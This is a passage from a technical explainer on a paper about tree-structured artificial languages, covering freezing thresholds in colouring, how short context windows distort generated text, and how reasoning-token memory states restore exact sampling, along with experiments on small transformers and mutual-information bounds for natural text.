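The paper's experiment on this language uses q = 3, d = 4 and h = 6, so a text has 4,096 leaves. Gaitonde and colleagues describe this case as lying in the frozen regime. The condition in Theorem 3.3 is not met: for q = 3, the formula gives 6.6, so each node would need at least seven children. The formula is meant for large q, however, and Semerjian computed directly how many children are needed for freezing to persist in trees of any height:

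| Colours | Children needed for lasting freezing | Value of q(log q + log log q + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 14 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 19 | 20.2 |

The formula is too strict for small q, but four children are still one too few. The calculation for this case is short. Suppose the root is red, so each child is blue or green with equal probability, and let p be the chance that a child's own leaves fix its colour. The root is frozen if at least one child is fixed as blue and at least one as green. The chance that no child is fixed as blue is (1 − p/2)^4, and the same holds for green. Subtracting both from 1, and adding back the case in which no child is fixed at all, gives

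p′ = 1 − 2(1 − p/2)^4 + (1 − p)^4.

A single leaf shows its own colour, so p starts at 1. The formula then gives the following values:

| Height of the subtree | Chance that the leaves fix its root |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.59 |

The decline continues in taller trees, to 0.31 at height 10 and 0.002 at height 14. With five children per node, the values settle at about 0.90. The experiment is therefore outside the frozen regime as strictly defined, for trees of unlimited height. It is close to the boundary, so the decline starts slowly. *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs* (2007) lists three colours with five neighbours per node (here one parent and four children) as exactly critical, and d = 4 also equals the Kesten–Stigum value (q − 1)².

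At height 6, freezing is still common enough to cause frequent failures. With the shortest window, each leaf depends only on the one before. Among four sibling leaves, each leaf after the first repeats the previous colour with probability 1/2 and takes each of the other two colours with probability 1/4. The four include all three colours with probability 9/32, or 28%, in which case their parent has no colour. A text contains 1,024 such groups, so the chance that every group is legal is (23/32)^1024, or about 10^(−147).

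For longer windows, a node has no colour left if its frozen children include all three colours. This happens when it has exactly three frozen children that all differ, or four that cover all the colours. The next table gives the results for a generator that can identify sibling blocks from punctuation.

| Leaves in the window | Share of the text | Nodes directly above the blocks | Chance that one of them has no colour | Legal texts, at most |
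|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 256 | 1/16 | 4 | 12% | 59% |
| 64 | 1/64 | 16 | 15% | 8% |
| 16 | 1/256 | 64 | 17% | 0.0005% |

The last column is an upper limit except in the first row, because conflicts can also arise further up the tree. These numbers are enough to explain why the trained models with short windows and no notes almost never produced a legal text. They don't match the paper's asymptotic prediction that no text is legal with any incomplete window, since the ideal generator would succeed nine times out of ten with a quarter of the text in its window. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism behind Theorem 3.3 but doesn't test the theorem's conditions.

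### Below the threshold

In Remark E.1, Gaitonde and colleagues say these failures would probably disappear if d were below the freezing threshold. Below it, the chance that a subtree's root is frozen falls doubly exponentially with the subtree's height (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Their example is d = q − 1, where a node is frozen only if all its children are frozen and have different colours. With four colours and three children, the chance is 22% for a subtree of height 1, 0.24% for height 2 and about three in a billion for height 3, so conflicts between blocks become very rare. A conflict somewhere in the text could still be likely only if the window were so short that it left a huge number of nodes above the blocks.

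Conflicts are impossible in this example because three children can rule out at most three of the four colours. Every node therefore has a legal colour, and every sequence of leaves is a valid text.

With three colours and four children, the remark's prediction holds, but only in much taller trees. In a text of height 20, a window that holds a subtree of height 14 covers 1/4,096 of the text. Each of the 1,024 nodes directly above the blocks then has less than a one in 100 million chance of having no colour left, so fewer than one text in 10,000 would be impossible. In the language used in the paper's experiment, a window that covers a tiny fraction of a very long text is therefore almost always enough to keep the text legal. For hard rules, the window must grow in proportion to the text only where freezing persists.

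Legal texts can still have the wrong frequencies. *Reconstruction of colourings without freezing* (2016) proves that, for large numbers of colours, the leaves carry information about the root even slightly below the freezing threshold. Semerjian gives an example with five colours, where freezing needs 14 children per node, but the leaves stay correlated with the root in trees of any height with only 13. In such cases the language still has dependencies that span the whole text, and a generator with a short window would presumably weaken them much as it does in the Ising language, without producing contradictions.

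### Drift and contradiction

Gaitonde and colleagues compare the colouring failure to a program whose functions compile separately but not together. For example, one function might return a date as text, while another function thousands of lines later subtracts that date from a number. Each function can be correct under some assumption about the rest of the program, but no single assumption makes both correct. The Ising failure is more like a program that runs but drifts between two styles.

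The Ising loss is gradual, whereas in the colouring language a single conflict makes the whole text illegal, and every additional node above the blocks is another chance for one. In the earlier example, with a window of 1/64 of the text, 85% of the nodes directly above the blocks have a colour left, but at most 8% of texts are legal.

A contradiction is easier to detect than drift. A program can read a finished text from the leaves upwards and reject it if any node has no colour left. When half of the texts pass, generating a new one after each rejection takes two attempts on average, but with a window of 16 leaves it would take at least 200,000. Even the texts that pass would not follow the distribution of the language. In the shortest-window case, 17.4% of the legal groups of four sibling leaves have only one colour, compared with 12.5% in the true language.

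Real language models also break hard rules for reasons unrelated to the window. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, asked four open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a short string of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. The models consistently failed, and did worse with unusual pairs such as angle brackets and braces than with round and square ones. A short string fits easily into any of these models' windows, so a broken rule in generated code does not by itself show that the model lacked context.

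If a programmer can write the rules down in advance, as with SQL syntax, separate software can block every token that would make a valid result impossible. Scribner and colleagues use an automaton with a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. The automaton never rereads earlier tokens, because its current state and stack contain everything about them that the rules require. For nested brackets, the stack holds only the brackets still open, so its size depends on how deeply the brackets are nested, not on the length of the text.

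## How do reasoning tokens restore the correct distribution?

The stack that keeps brackets correct holds only the earlier tokens that the rest of the text still depends on. A similar list for the tree language ensures that texts are legal and occur with their true frequencies. Gaitonde and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.4 with an explicit algorithm that goes through the tree depth-first, finishing each branch before starting the next.

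### The memory state and the steps

With blocks of one leaf, the memory state contains the list of values on the path from the root to the current leaf's parent, along with the address of the next leaf. The address has one digit for each level of the tree. In a tree of height 2, for example, 2.3 is the third leaf under the second hidden node. Addresses advance like an odometer. The last digit goes up by one each time, and after reaching d it returns to 1 and the digit to its left goes up.

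For each leaf, the model does the following:

1. It finds the last digit of the address that is not 1. The node that this digit selects is new, and so is every node below it on the path. The model reads the value of the new node's parent from the memory state and draws the new values from the top down, each from its parent's value according to the transition rule. At the first leaf every digit is 1, so the model draws the whole path, including the root.
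2. It writes the last value it has drawn, which is the leaf.
3. It writes a new memory state with the current path values and the next address.

With larger blocks, the address leads to the root of a block instead of a leaf. The model then writes all the block's leaves in one step, as a fresh sample from a small tree whose root has the value the model just drew.

### A run on nine leaves

The nine-leaf Ising text from the first example, + + + − − − + + −, illustrates the algorithm. The tree has d = 3 and h = 2, and each child has a 95% chance of matching its parent.

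| Step | Path values read (root, parent) | Address read | Hidden values drawn | Leaf written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.1 | root +, first parent + | + |
| 2 | +, + | 1.2 | none | + |
| 3 | +, + | 1.3 | none | + |
| 4 | +, + | 2.1 | second parent − | − |
| 5 | +, − | 2.2 | none | − |
| 6 | +, − | 2.3 | none | − |
| 7 | +, − | 3.1 | third parent + | + |
| 8 | +, + | 3.2 | none | + |
| 9 | +, + | 3.3 | none | − |

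At each step, the model reads the memory state it wrote at the previous step. At step 4, the state still contains the parent value of the finished first group. The model doesn't use that value and replaces it with the − it has just drawn. The root's + stays in the state until the end.

At step 7, the generator without notes went wrong by making the third parent negative with a probability of about 90%. When the model with notes reads a positive root, it makes the third parent positive with a probability of 95%. It reads a negative root in half of the texts that begin + + + − − −, so overall the third parent is positive half the time, as it should be.

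The same steps work in the colouring language, where the model now chooses the root's colour before it writes the first leaf. If the root is blue, the model samples every parent's colour from red and green, so it can never write a group that requires a blue parent, like the third group in the earlier impossible text.

### Why the result is exact

In the true language, the probability of a complete set of values, hidden ones included, is the probability of the root's value multiplied by one factor for each edge of the tree. The run above has ten edges where child and parent agree and two where they differ, so its probability is

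1/2 × 0.95^10 × 0.05^2 ≈ 0.00075.

The broadcast process fills the tree level by level and the algorithm fills it branch by branch, but both draw each node exactly once, after its parent and with the same probabilities given the parent's value. The joint probability of all thirteen values is the product of these probabilities, which doesn't depend on the order of the draws. Both methods therefore produce the same joint distribution over the thirteen values, and over the nine that remain when the hidden ones are removed.

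This argument holds for any transition rule, above or below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and with or without freezing. It requires that siblings be drawn independently given their parent's value, as they are in every broadcast process. In the related model that Ren and colleagues study, siblings can depend on one another, so the state would also have to hold siblings that the model has drawn but not yet expanded.

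Since the distribution is exact, every statistic from the earlier sections returns to its true value. In the Ising example with height 8, the normalised variance rises from 215 to 1,377, and in the colouring language every generated text is legal.

Each draw in the algorithm involves only one parent and one child, so it never compares distant leaves. In the Ising language, each draw is a single biased coin toss. The first and last of the 6,561 leaves agree with the correct probability because both descend from the same recorded root. The model in the proof doesn't read the leaves it has already written, since the memory state contains everything from the past that affects later tokens.

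Theorem 3.4 establishes that such a model exists. It does not show that a transformer will learn the algorithm from examples.

### Guessing and committing

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives a simple example of the difference between inferring a hidden value and recording it. Every token in a sequence equals the result of one hidden toss of a fair coin, except for an occasional random flip. This sequence is a tree with one level, and with a flip probability of 5% it is the Ising language with ρ = 0.9.

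A model that records the coin needs only one rule, which is to write the recorded value 95% of the time. Without that record, the model has to calculate the odds for each new token from the number of tokens of each kind so far. This formula is more complicated, but the odds are still exact if the model can see all the earlier tokens, so repeatedly inferring a hidden value is not in itself an error.

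The error arises when the context window holds only some of the evidence. In the true sequence, the correlation between two tokens is 0.81 at every distance. If the window holds one token, the model can do no better than repeat that token with a probability of 90.5%. This gives neighbouring tokens the correct correlation, but tokens ten places apart have a correlation of only 0.81^10, or about 0.12.

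In the tree, the generator without notes replaces each block's root with a guess from the leaves, and the rest of the text follows that guess even when it is wrong. A model with notes draws a node's value once and uses it for everything below that node. It has to do this for every node on the path, because knowing only the last block's root would hardly help.

The model also has to make this commitment at random, with the correct probabilities. If it always recorded + as the root, nearly all its texts would lean the same way.

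Fleuret applies the same reasoning to a model that writes film reviews. An ordinary transformer infers the review's sentiment from the words written so far, without ever explicitly choosing it, so a few ambiguous or mistaken words can make the review inconsistent. A single hidden yes-or-no value, sampled at the start, would determine whether the whole review is positive or negative.

Notes also let a model make its choices in a different order from the one the reader sees. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) study a task where a model has to write two sibling nodes of a graph followed by their parent. If the parent came first, each token would follow from the previous ones by a simple rule, but with the siblings first, the model has to plan the parent before it writes anything. They argue that sampling one hidden plan and following it is easier than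 averaging over all possible plans at every token. In the tree language, the memory state lets a model sample the parent first even though the parent never appears in the text.

### A small state and a long trace

For d = 3 and h = 8, the path has eight values of + or −, and the address has eight digits from 1 to 3. Including a blank path for the start, there are (2^8 + 1) × 3^8 = 1,686,177 possible states, so the memory state needs 20.7 bits. A window that covered the whole text would hold 6,561 bits. The address takes up 12.7 of the 20.7 bits, and the content takes up the other 8.

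In general, the state takes about h · log₂(d|Σ|) bits, where |Σ| is the number of possible values. The height h is log_d n, where n is the text length, so the state grows only as log n. A tree of height 16 has about 43 million leaves, and its state takes 41.4 bits.

The trace length, the total number of reasoning tokens over the whole output, grows much faster. The model has to write the state again for every block, and it has to write all of it, because any part it left out would soon slide out of the window. Suppose that each value and each digit takes one token and that two more tokens mark the start and end of the state, as in the paper's experiments. For a text of 6,561 leaves, the costs are then:

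| Leaves per block | Size of the state in bits | Tokens per state | States written | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 | 18 | 6,561 | 118,098 |
| 9 | 15.5 | 14 | 729 | 10,206 |
| 81 | 10.4 | 10 | 81 | 810 |
| 729 | 5.5 | 6 | 9 | 54 |

With a fixed block size, the number of states grows in proportion to the text, and each state also gets slightly longer. In the first row, the notes are eighteen times as long as the text. Larger blocks make the trace far shorter but need a larger window. With blocks of 81 leaves, the generator without notes reached 16% of the true variance. A 10.4-bit state raised this to 100%, and the notes added about one token for every eight leaves.

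The old state must stay in the window until the new one is complete. With one leaf per block, a window of 36 tokens is enough for this. Without notes, even a window of 729 leaves gave 71% of the true variance.

Most of the trace is copying. On average, one and a half digits of the address change from one leaf to the next, and the model draws a new hidden value only every second step. The theorem assumes error-free copying, but a long trace leaves many chances for error. Suppose each rewriting flips the recorded root with a probability of one in 10,000. The root in the last state would then have a correlation of only 0.27 with the original if each block held one leaf, but 0.98 if each held 81, because the root would be rewritten far fewer times.

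The distinction between state and trace applies to computation in general. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) let a model mark off a stretch of reasoning with special tokens. Once the model has written the result, software deletes the reasoning and keeps only the result. Yang and colleagues prove that a computation with T steps and S cells of memory then requires a number of generated tokens proportional to T, but a context proportional only to S. In their tests on logical formulas with ten variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", deletion reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. The model still had to generate all the reasoning, so a long trace doesn't show that a task needs a large memory.

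### Hidden variables in language models

Statisticians call quantities that influence the data but do not appear in it latent variables. Theorem 3.4 describes a latent-variable autoregressive model, which draws hidden and visible symbols in turn and shows the reader only the visible ones. *Improving Sequential Latent Variable Models with Autoregressive Flows* (2020) gives the general form. If x_t is the visible symbol at step t and z_t the hidden one, each step contributes the factor

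p(z_t | earlier x and z) · p(x_t | earlier x, and z up to step t).

In the tree language the formula becomes simpler, because the current memory state replaces everything earlier.

Latent variables, such as hidden tokens, can extend what a next-token model can represent even when its context covers the whole text. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this with texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfies it. Such a text is easy to check but hard to write from left to right, because after the formula the model has to determine which first value can still lead to a solution, and this may require solving the formula. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no next-token model of reasonable size can give positive probability to all the valid texts and no others. But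 a model with hidden tokens can choose the values first, write a formula that they satisfy, and then copy out the values.

The hidden symbols have to come before the text they govern. Lin and colleagues show that if the symbols come at the end, an ordinary model could produce the same visible texts without them.

Latent variables make the probability of a finished text hard to compute. The run on nine leaves had a probability of 0.00075, but other hidden values could have led to the same text. Adding up all sixteen combinations of the four hidden signs gives the text's total probability, 0.00083. With 3,280 hidden nodes there are 2^3280 combinations, far too many to list. In the tree language, the sum can instead proceed from the leaves upwards, one node at a time. Latent-variable models in general have no such shortcut, and Lin and colleagues point out that restricting them to cases where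 the sum is easy limits what they can represent.

Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) note in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* that the hard distributions in these proofs are artificial. For the tree language, a model that saw the whole text could compute every next-token probability efficiently, so the hidden values help because the window is short.

A short window also restricts when the model can draw the hidden values. In their proofs, Lin and colleagues place all the hidden values before the visible ones. With this order, the model would have to keep 3,280 hidden values in memory at once for the tree of height 8. The depth-first algorithm needs only eight at a time, because it draws each value just before the first leaf that depends on it and no longer needs it after the last such leaf.

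Latent variables can also be vectors or random bits instead of tokens. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, use hidden vectors to guide a transformer as it generates text. Fleuret's model receives random bits in its middle layer, and during training a second network selects bits that fit the example text.

Fleuret tested how much information the hidden bits should carry, using 64-character strings that contain a run of eight identical letters at a random position and some scattered noise. With the tightest limit, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. With a somewhat looser limit, the bits encoded only the position of the run, the one choice in this task that many characters depend on. With the loosest limit, the bits encoded the entire string during training, and the model then generated incorrect strings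 from random bits.

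## Do trained transformers behave as the theory predicts?

The theorems describe an ideal generator, and the one about notes establishes only that a suitable model exists. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training makes a transformer behave like either of them. Gaitonde and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both tree languages, some with notes and some without, and compared the generated texts with the theory's predictions.

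### The network and its training

Gaitonde and colleagues used *nanochat*, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training small language models. Hugging Face's *NanoChat* (2025) describes the network as a compact decoder-only transformer, the type that predicts each token from the ones before it. A single setting, the number of layers, determines its size. The team chose ten layers, slightly more than the eight levels of their tallest tree. By the rule in *Porting nanochat to Transformers*, a ten-layer network represents each token by 640 numbers, which implies roughly 50 million weights. According to Karpathy's documentation, a model with about 26 layers matches the ability of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

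Each model learned by next-token prediction on chunks of freshly generated text. Each training run used 1.6 to 5.2 billion tokens and took three to ten hours on two A100 GPUs.

Gaitonde and colleagues trained a separate model for each window size. The windows were the powers of two from 16 to 2,048 tokens for models without notes, and ranged from 64 to 2,048 tokens for models with notes. The models generated one token at a time with a sliding window, a case the proofs don't cover.

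### Punctuation

A leaf doesn't show where it stands in the tree, so the texts contain punctuation tokens. One follows each group of sibling leaves, and its type depends on how large a subtree has just ended. With a comma after a group of three leaves and a full stop after a subtree of nine, a text might begin

+ + + , − − − , + + − .

and continue with the next nine leaves. Gaitonde and colleagues compare these tokens to the commas, full stops and paragraph breaks of ordinary writing. A tree of height 8 needs seven kinds. Its 6,561 leaves and 2,186 punctuation tokens make a text of 8,747 tokens.

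A model with a short window can infer only part of its position from punctuation. Punctuation tokens that end a subtree of 27 leaves (or a larger one) are 36 tokens apart, so a window of 64 tokens always contains at least one. Tokens that end a subtree of 81 leaves are 108 tokens apart and often lie outside the window. The window then doesn't always show whether the model is finishing the second or the third subtree of 27 within the larger one, so the model has to guess which punctuation token comes next. The ideal generator is similarly uncertain because it randomly draws how far up the tree two neighbouring blocks meet. A model with notes can read its position from the address in its memory state.

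### How the reasoning models learned their notes

Gaitonde and colleagues trained the reasoning models on texts with correct notes inserted at regular intervals. Each note gives the memory state at that position, which the program that generates the text can compute because it also generates the text's hidden values. The models learned to predict the notes just like the rest of the text. When a trained model generates text, a small wrapper program removes the notes from the output.

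A state lists the hidden values on the path from the root to the parent of the last leaf, each followed by a digit that gives the next turn on the path. In the nine-leaf example, the state after the third leaf is

+ 1 + 3

because the root is +, the path goes to its first child, this child is also +, and the last leaf was its third. The final 3 shows that the group is complete, so a punctuation token comes next. After that token, the state shrinks to "+ 1" and two padding tokens, because the next parent has no value yet. With a start and an end marker, every state has 2h + 2 tokens, or 18 for a tree of height 8.

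Since the old state has to stay in the window until the new one is complete, height 8 requires at least 36 tokens. The smallest power of two that works is therefore 64, which leaves room for at most 29 output tokens between states. The number of reasoning tokens needed for a whole text follows from this limit:

| Window in tokens | Most output tokens between states | States per text | Reasoning tokens per text |
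|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29 | 302 | 5,436 |
| 128 | 93 | 95 | 1,710 |
| 256 | 221 | 40 | 720 |
| 512 | 477 | 19 | 342 |
| 1,024 | 989 | 9 | 162 |
| 2,048 | 2,013 | 5 | 90 |

These are minimums, because the paper does not state which intervals the experiments used. (Its appendix also gives a looser limit, which would allow 47 output tokens in a window of 64. That limit leaves room for only one copy of the state and contradicts the requirement stated earlier in the same appendix.)

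Longer intervals between states make the task harder than in the proof's algorithm, where the model draws each hidden value before it writes the leaves below. A stretch of 29 output tokens contains about 22 leaves, and several of their parents are new, so the model writes the leaves below them without having recorded those parents' values. When it writes the next state, it has to use the leaves to infer the values still on its path and commit to them. The result can still be exact, because the window contains the old state and everything written since, and nothing earlier affects the rest of the text. But the network has to learn some inference as well as copying and random sampling.

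### Results for the Ising language

For the Ising language, Gaitonde and colleagues used trees with d = 3, h = 8 and ρ = 0.9. They generated at least 1,000 texts per model and measured the variance and excess kurtosis of the sum of the leaves. They also simulated the ideal generator and counted its punctuation as part of the window, so a block of 81 leaves corresponds to 108 tokens. The next table compares that generator's theoretical normalised variance with the straight-line approximation from Theorem 3.1. The true value is 1,377.

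| Window in tokens | Ideal generator | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37 | 37 |
| 36 | 90 | 90 |
| 108 | 215 | 220 |
| 324 | 498 | 530 |
| 972 | 972 | 1,300 |
| 2,916 | 1,318 | 3,100 |

The approximation works well for small windows and fails for large ones, which miss only a few levels of the tree.

According to Gaitonde and colleagues, the trained models without notes closely match the predictions across a wide range of windows. As the window shrinks, their variance falls below the true value and approaches the straight line, on which halving the window divides the variance by about 1.75. Their excess kurtosis rises from the true value of about −1.72 towards 0.

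The models with notes stay close to the true variance and kurtosis even with a window of 64 tokens, less than a hundredth of the text. Without notes, the ideal generator with the same window would have a variance between 90 and 215, and its typical sum would be between about 770 and 1,190 away from zero, compared with about 3,000 in the true language.

The models without notes do about as well as the ideal generator, so missing information is a more likely cause of their failure than poor training or too small a network. Either of those could have been responsible if the models' variance had been far below the ideal generator's.

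The comparison is approximate, however, because the ideal generator uses more text than its nominal window suggests. It draws leaves in blocks of 81, and each leaf depends on the whole previous block as well as the others in its own block, so by the last leaf it is using 161 leaves. A transformer with a window of 108 tokens never has more than 81 leaves in view. The transformer can also read its position at least partly from the punctuation, while the ideal generator has to guess. The first difference favors the ideal generator and the second favors the transformer, but nobody has measured the size of either.

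Gaitonde and colleagues publish these results as curves, not tables, and don't report how much repeated training runs differ. With 1,000 texts and a bell-shaped distribution, the sampling error is about 4.5% for the variance and 0.15 for the excess kurtosis. These errors are small enough to tell one cluster of sums from two, but too large to confirm the small remaining kurtosis of about −0.2 that the theory predicts for blocks of 81 leaves. They plot the variance on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% shortfall would be hard to see.

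### Results for the colouring language

The experiments on the colouring language used trees of height 6, with three colours and four children per node, and the same windows as before. A program checked whether any colouring of the hidden nodes was compatible with the leaves of each generated text. Models with small windows and no notes almost never produced a valid text, while models with notes almost always did.

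The paper compares these results with Theorem 3.3's prediction, a flat line at zero. But this language doesn't meet the theorem's condition, so the results for trained models without notes should rise above zero at windows much shorter than the whole text. The ideal generator's limit was 59% for blocks that take up 320 tokens, including punctuation, and 90% for blocks that take up 1,280. Both lengths are within the range of windows in the experiment.

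The models with notes passed a demanding test. Each text has 5,119 tokens including punctuation, and with a window of 64 tokens a model must also write at least 1,946 reasoning tokens. To succeed on even 95% of texts, it could make only about one fatal error per 138,000 tokens. These models had a larger window than they needed. At height 6 a state takes 14 tokens, so two copies and a few output tokens would also fit into a window of 32, a size that Gaitonde and colleagues did not try with notes.

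### What the experiments leave open

Each language was tested in only one way. The Ising statistics depend on the sum of the leaves, so shuffling the leaves of every text would destroy the tree without changing the statistics. A model can also produce valid colourings but the wrong mixture of texts. The results are consistent with a model that samples the true language, but they don't establish that its whole distribution is correct. Measuring how often leaves agree at each distance would be a stronger test and would need no further training.

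None of the models had a window large enough for a whole text. The largest window, 2,048 tokens, covers 23% of an Ising text and 40% of a colouring text. The experiments therefore don't show that the same network would reproduce the language without notes if its window covered the whole text.

Work on other artificial languages partly fills this gap. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on context-free grammars, sets of rules that expand each symbol into a string of further symbols. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) reports that these networks had 12 layers and reached nearly perfect accuracy on texts of up to 729 tokens, from a language with more than 10^80 valid strings. Some of their attention heads worked upwards from the text, combining symbols into the symbol they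 had been expanded from. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites a recent finding that an upward pass of this kind is enough for exact inference in a related tree language, and that trained transformers can find this solution. Both results make it more plausible that a transformer can use everything in its window well, as the k-gram ansatz assumes.

The Ising language is an easy test of the ansatz, though, because it has only two symbols and the same copying rule applies at every level. In the language of *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), each of 32 symbols has eight randomly chosen expansions, so a network has to learn which 256 of 1,024 possible pairs are legal, separately for each of five levels. The researchers trained theirs with four passes over 268 million sentences of only 32 tokens each. A network that learns its language imperfectly may fall short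 of the ideal predictor for reasons unrelated to the window.

Gaitonde and colleagues tested only one architecture at one depth, and other types of network might also approach the ideal at a different speed. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens in a fixed local pattern, improve faster than transformers on data from a similar tree language.

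Their trees are also regular, with the same number of children at every node. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses a language in which each node has either two or three children with equal probability. In that language, a model could no longer determine when a subtree ends from its address alone, and its notes would also have to include the number of children of each node on the path. Gaitonde and colleagues suggest more general structures for future work.

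They also did not vary ρ. With ρ = 0.5, below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, a short window captures most of the variance, so notes should make little difference. If a trained model still lost most of the variance there, that would be evidence against the theory's explanation. The published setting is far above the threshold, so it can't test this.

The comparison between models with and without notes changes three things at once. A model with notes can store hidden values as it generates text, and unlike the other model, it was trained on the correct hidden values. It also performs more computation for each leaf because it produces more tokens. Gaitonde and colleagues did not train a control model with the same number of uninformative extra tokens. Such a control would directly test the k-gram ansatz's prediction that these tokens would not help, and would even do harm by taking up room in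 the window.

The data generator produced the notes, so every training text demonstrated how to maintain a suitable memory state. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to do this from such demonstrations, but they don't test whether it can learn what to write without them.

The paper is still in its first version, from May 2026, and no replication or follow-up on the same language seems to have appeared by early December. A lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason, since the code is public and each of these missing controls would take only hours of training on two GPUs.

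## When is a short memory state enough?

A memory state that records the path from the root to the next leaf is enough to sample the tree language exactly, and its size grows only as log n. For some other languages, no state of that size is enough. The size needed depends on how much information the text before a given point contains about the text after it.

### A lower bound on memory

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that lands on heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits. Cut a text at some point, and call the part before the cut P (past) and the part after it F (future). Their mutual information is

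I(P; F) = H(F) − H(F | P),

the uncertainty about F for someone who has not read P, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has.

When a model reaches the cut, P can influence F only through the output tokens W that are still in the window and through the memory state M. It follows that

I(P; F) ≤ I(W, M; F) ≤ bits in W + bits in M.

The left-hand step is the data-processing inequality. If P affects F only through W and M, then P can't contain more information about F than W and M together do. The right-hand step holds because a string of b bits can't carry more than b bits of information about anything. If the model samples a language exactly, I(P; F) is the language's own mutual information, so the window and the memory state together must hold at least that many bits, wherever the cut falls.

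Most of the bits in a window are usually irrelevant to the distant future, so a tighter bound is more useful. Let O be the text that is too old for the window. The same argument with W held fixed gives I(O; F | W) ≤ bits in M. The memory state must therefore hold the information that O provides about the future beyond what W provides.

The argument also gives a minimum error for a model with too little memory. If W and M hold m bits in total, they can take at most 2^m values. Average the model's predictions over all these values to get one fixed distribution. Whatever the past, the model gives a continuation at most 2^m times its probability under that distribution. In the true language, knowing the past raises the probability of the actual continuation by a factor of 2^I on average (geometric mean). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true continuations and the model's is therefore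 at least I − m bits.

Some languages need much more memory than this lower bound. *Prediction with a Short Memory* cites distributions for which the shortest adequate note, computed from the past, is exponentially longer than the mutual information. The tree language is not one of these cases. In the example with d = 3, h = 8 and ρ = 0.9, the first third of the text is connected to the rest only through the root, and the two parts share at most 0.64 bits, while the path-shaped state uses one bit to record the root.

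### A tree and a copied string

In the Ising language, the two sides of a cut share at most one bit per level of the tree, so their mutual information is at most of order log n. Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, it does grow at that rate at a typical cut. About a third of the ancestors there have finished branches on the left and unwritten ones on the right, and each of these adds some shared information. Below the threshold, the leaves of a tall branch reveal almost nothing about its top, so the total stays bounded. (The bound ignores the address in the memory state, since anyone who knows where the cut is also knows the position.)

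The memory state has to be long for a text that consists of 1,000 random decimal digits followed by the same 1,000 digits. At the midpoint, the first half completely determines the second, so the two halves share 3,322 bits of information. A window with the last 64 digits holds 213 of those bits, and the memory state has to hold the other 3,109, which takes 936 digits. A larger vocabulary would shorten the memory state, but only by a constant factor. With 100,000 different tokens, each token can hold up to 16.6 bits, so about 200 tokens could encode all 1,000 digits. Encoding a string twice as long would still take twice as many tokens.

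Short notes are not enough for a model with a short window to repeat a random 1,000-digit string, which takes about 3,322 bits to store. If the window and the notes together hold m bits, the model repeats the string correctly with a probability of at most 2^(m − 3,322). With 100 bits missing, that is less than one in 10^30. A model whose window holds 1,000 digits can do the task perfectly without notes, because it only has to copy the oldest digit in view each time.

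This argument requires the string to be random. If a short program had produced the digits from a 50-bit seed, a state holding the seed and the current position would be enough, although the model would then have to recompute the digits.

### How much does natural text need?

Whether log-sized notes could be enough for English depends on how the mutual information between two halves of a text grows with the text's length. Wolfgang Hilberg suggested in 1990 that the entropy of text follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), this was a rough estimate from sequences of at most 100 symbols. Longer sequences were hard to study because nobody can count how often each possible thousand-word passage occurs.

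In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated mutual information with large language models instead of counts. They cut passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919 in half, then used LLaMA 3.1 405B to compute the probability of each second half with and without the first. Their estimate was the average difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. The models normally treat their input as the start of a text, which gives wrong probabilities when a second half begins mid-sentence, so the team corrected the probabilities of the first two tokens with frequency counts. As a check, they also paired first halves with second halves from other passages and compared the probabilities. With both methods, the estimates followed a power law, L^β for a passage of L tokens, at lengths up to thousands of tokens.

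The exponent depended on the model, the texts and the method. Lufkin and colleagues report that these results range from about 0.57 to 0.76. In their own measurements from November 2026, they used four other models and documents of up to about 131,000 tokens. They found exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, over three orders of magnitude in length. With an exponent of 0.6, the halves of a text that is a thousand times longer share about 63 times as much information. In a two-valued tree language with three children per node, the same increase in length adds at most about six bits of shared information.

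Part of this information lies in the order of the earlier text. Lufkin and colleagues shuffled the distant past in chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens, leaving the most recent chunk in place. Shuffling made the past less useful for predicting what followed, and the smallest chunks had the greatest effect. A note that listed only the words used so far, without their order, would therefore omit some useful information.

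Lin and Tegmark's earlier finding that the information between single characters falls as a power of the distance doesn't show whether a short memory state is enough. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of number sequences in which the information between single positions falls in exactly the same way. The information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of the length in the first family, but only as its logarithm in the second. English seems to resemble the first family, and the tree language resembles the second.

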